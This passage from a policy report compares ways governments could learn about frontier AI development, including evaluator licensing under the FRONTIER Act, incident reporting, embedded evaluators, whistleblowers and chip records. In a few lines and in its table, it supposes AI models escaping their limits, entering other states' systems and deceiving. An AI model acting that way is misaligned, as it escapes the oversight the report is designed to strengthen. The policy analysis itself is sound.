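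The FRONTIER Act deals with this by letting evaluators propose their own methods when they apply for a licence. They would also explain how they would keep the methods up to date, and would lose the licence if the methods became obsolete. This is sensible, but two evaluators might then measure different things, and another state would have trouble comparing their results.

Collecting many of the missing facts requires no new science. A company can already record which models it runs internally, how long they work unsupervised, when one escaped its limits and how many chips it used. Governments could start by requiring companies to report those facts, and add judgements about danger as the tests improve.

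### How the measures compare

For the next year or two, a combination of incident reports, chip records and published findings from embedded evaluators looks most useful to other states. Government evaluators would add the most to a government's own knowledge, but using them would require a new law and many new staff.

| Measure | Facts it would supply | How officials could check them | Fitness for sharing abroad |
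|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure lists | How companies use, supervise and restrict internal models | Compare with company records | Good for rules and safeguards in outline, poor for test scores |
| Federal incident reports | Thefts, escapes and deception, once the company notices them | Examine logs and ask victims | Good, especially for states whose systems a model has entered |
| Licensed private evaluators | Whether safeguards are adequate, including for internal use | Read the evidence or order a second assessment | Good for the redacted version, poor for the full report |
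| Government evaluators inside companies | What unreleased models can do | Run the tests themselves | Good for brief conclusions, poor for methods and anything classified |
| Embedded evaluators such as METR | Whatever they publish | No known right to the evidence | Very good, since other states can read the reports directly |
| Protected whistleblowers | Problems the company has hidden or misunderstood | Demand the records | Poor until the records confirm the account |
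| Chip and cloud records | Who has large clusters and could carry out large training runs | Compare sales, rentals and power use | Good for national totals, poor for military sites |
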